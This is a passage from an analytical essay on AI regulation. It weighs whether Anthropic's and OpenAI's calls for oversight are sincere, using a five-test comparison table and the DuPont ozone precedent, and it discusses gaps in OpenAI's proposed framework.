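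The race to the top works by making responsible behaviour profitable, which leads selfish companies to behave responsibly too. The better it works, the harder it is to infer a company's motives from its safety practices. Amodei could fairly reply that he cares more about the behaviour than the motive. But companies may drop practices they adopted for profit once those stop being profitable, so the race to the top works best when a law later makes those practices compulsory.

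### Five tests for two companies

Five questions help separate a serious request for oversight from a convenient one. The table applies them to Anthropic and OpenAI as of early December 2026.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Would the proposal bind the company? | Yes. Its framework would cover its own models, and it has adopted parts of its later plan already | Partly. Federal testing would be compulsory, but OpenAI could ignore the result |
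| What does it cost the company? | A 14-day wait, a six-week training delay and some risk of leaks, partly offset by a better reputation | Little so far, though the proposed audits and liability would cost more |
| Can the company withdraw? | Yes, from everything except the laws it helped to pass | Yes, from its voluntary testing agreements |
| Would the proposal displace stronger rules? | Not under the June framework, but the draft bill would have | Possibly, if Congress overrode the states before federal testing worked |
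| Does its lobbying match its speeches? | In Massachusetts, yes. In the draft bill, no | Not consistently. Altman proposed licences in 2023 and opposed release approvals in 2025 |

Anthropic does better on the first two tests and has a mixed record on the last two. It has done more to bind itself than OpenAI has, which is real evidence of sincerity, but it could reverse almost everything it has done. The exceptions are the several state laws it has helped to pass, which it must follow even if it changes its mind. Those laws were fairly mild, though, so Anthropic gave up fairly little by supporting them.

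OpenAI's record fits the suspicious reading better. In its defence, it has reason to fear fifty different state laws, and its framework would require more of the company than current federal law does. Altman may also have changed his mind about licensing. But from 2023 to 2025 the company's requests generally moved towards lighter rules, and its 2026 plan still lets OpenAI decide whether to release a model.

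The tests produce odd results for companies that have asked for less oversight. Meta refused to sign Europe's code of practice and spends heavily on candidates who favour light regulation, so its lobbying matches its speeches fairly well, but that doesn't make its models any safer. Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, even though the bill could have covered xAI. That counts in his favour, but xAI's own safety thresholds are effectively non-binding, and he could have made them binding without waiting for anyone else.

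### When motives and rules come apart

A sincere company can still propose a bad law. Its lobbyists may trade away important clauses to win votes, or its leaders may trust their own staff so much that they see no need for a strict outsider. If Amodei's account of the draft bill is accurate, this can also happen simply because the person with the strong views doesn't read the document.

Selfish companies can also produce good rules. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, and historians still argue about how much this influenced its decision, but the limits worked. OpenAI's plan could likewise do some good by giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent funding and a legal right to test models before release, even if OpenAI mainly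 wanted to be rid of state laws.

For this reason, Khan set aside why OpenAI wrote its framework and asked what would make it work. This is usually the better approach for legislators, who can examine a bill but not a chief executive's motives. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Congress should reject them only if they would not work, since a good rule is no worse for coming from a company that might profit from it.

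A company's motives matter more where a rule leaves gaps. OpenAI's framework never defines "severe risk", although its testing, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on the term. It would also let companies decide what to redact. A sincere company would probably fill such gaps sensibly, while a self-interested one would use them to escape the rule. Legislators can avoid guessing at motives by defining the terms themselves and giving someone other than the company the final say over redactions.

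Outsiders could ask companies for a commitment that is expensive to fake, such as a prepaid five-year contract with an evaluator whom the company could not dismiss over the evaluator's findings. Some sincere companies might refuse, but accepting would be much better evidence of a company's motives than another essay.
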